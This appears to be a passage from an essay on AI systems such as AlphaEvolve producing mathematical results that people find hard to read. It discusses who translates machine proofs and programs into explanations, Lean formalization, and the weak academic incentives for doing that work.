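FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, works on longer programs. In 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 problems. Sometimes they had it write a program that searched for one good answer, and the resulting code mostly shows how the search went. At other times the program had to work for problems of every size, which pushed AlphaEvolve towards a general pattern that a person might recognise. One of its constructions, for a problem about sets of points that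 nearly contain a line through every point, led Tao to find a better one by hand and write a separate paper about it.

These are good examples of people drawing an idea from a machine, but neither team reported how often it happened. Even in a readable language, a long program full of unexplained numbers can be very hard to follow. FunSearch's code helped because it was short and mathematicians took the trouble to read it.

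### Who does the explaining?

Having people on the team doesn't guarantee that people can understand the findings. OpenAI made its October release on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, and Moshkovitz still couldn't read the Unique Games paper. Scientists ran every round of the OpenKnot contest, yet two of the AI-designed RNA molecules had contacts that apparently no one had designed.

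When a result did become readable, someone had usually taken on the task of making it so. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did this for 3SUM, and four experts did it for the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. Some companies routinely do this. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's system produces a proof in Lean, and human mathematicians then write an academic explanation of it.

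Translating human mathematics into Lean needs the same attention. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think that a careful, coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage.

AI may be able to do the explaining. Astra gathered the scattered claims of the Unique Games paper for Moshkovitz when she asked, and Doğan questions the assumption that AI's abilities will stop at proving theorems. A model that can explain results clearly could shorten the 90 years considerably. But readers can easily think they understand a fluent explanation when they don't. The chess study suggests a better test of understanding, which is whether people can solve, without help, a new problem that requires the idea.

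For now, the people who could write the explanations have weak reasons to do so. Vassilevska Williams has said she is reluctant to submit the 3SUM paper to a leading conference because her field is so divided over who deserves credit for such work. A young researcher who spends three months making a machine's proof readable may produce a paper that hiring committees don't count as a discovery.
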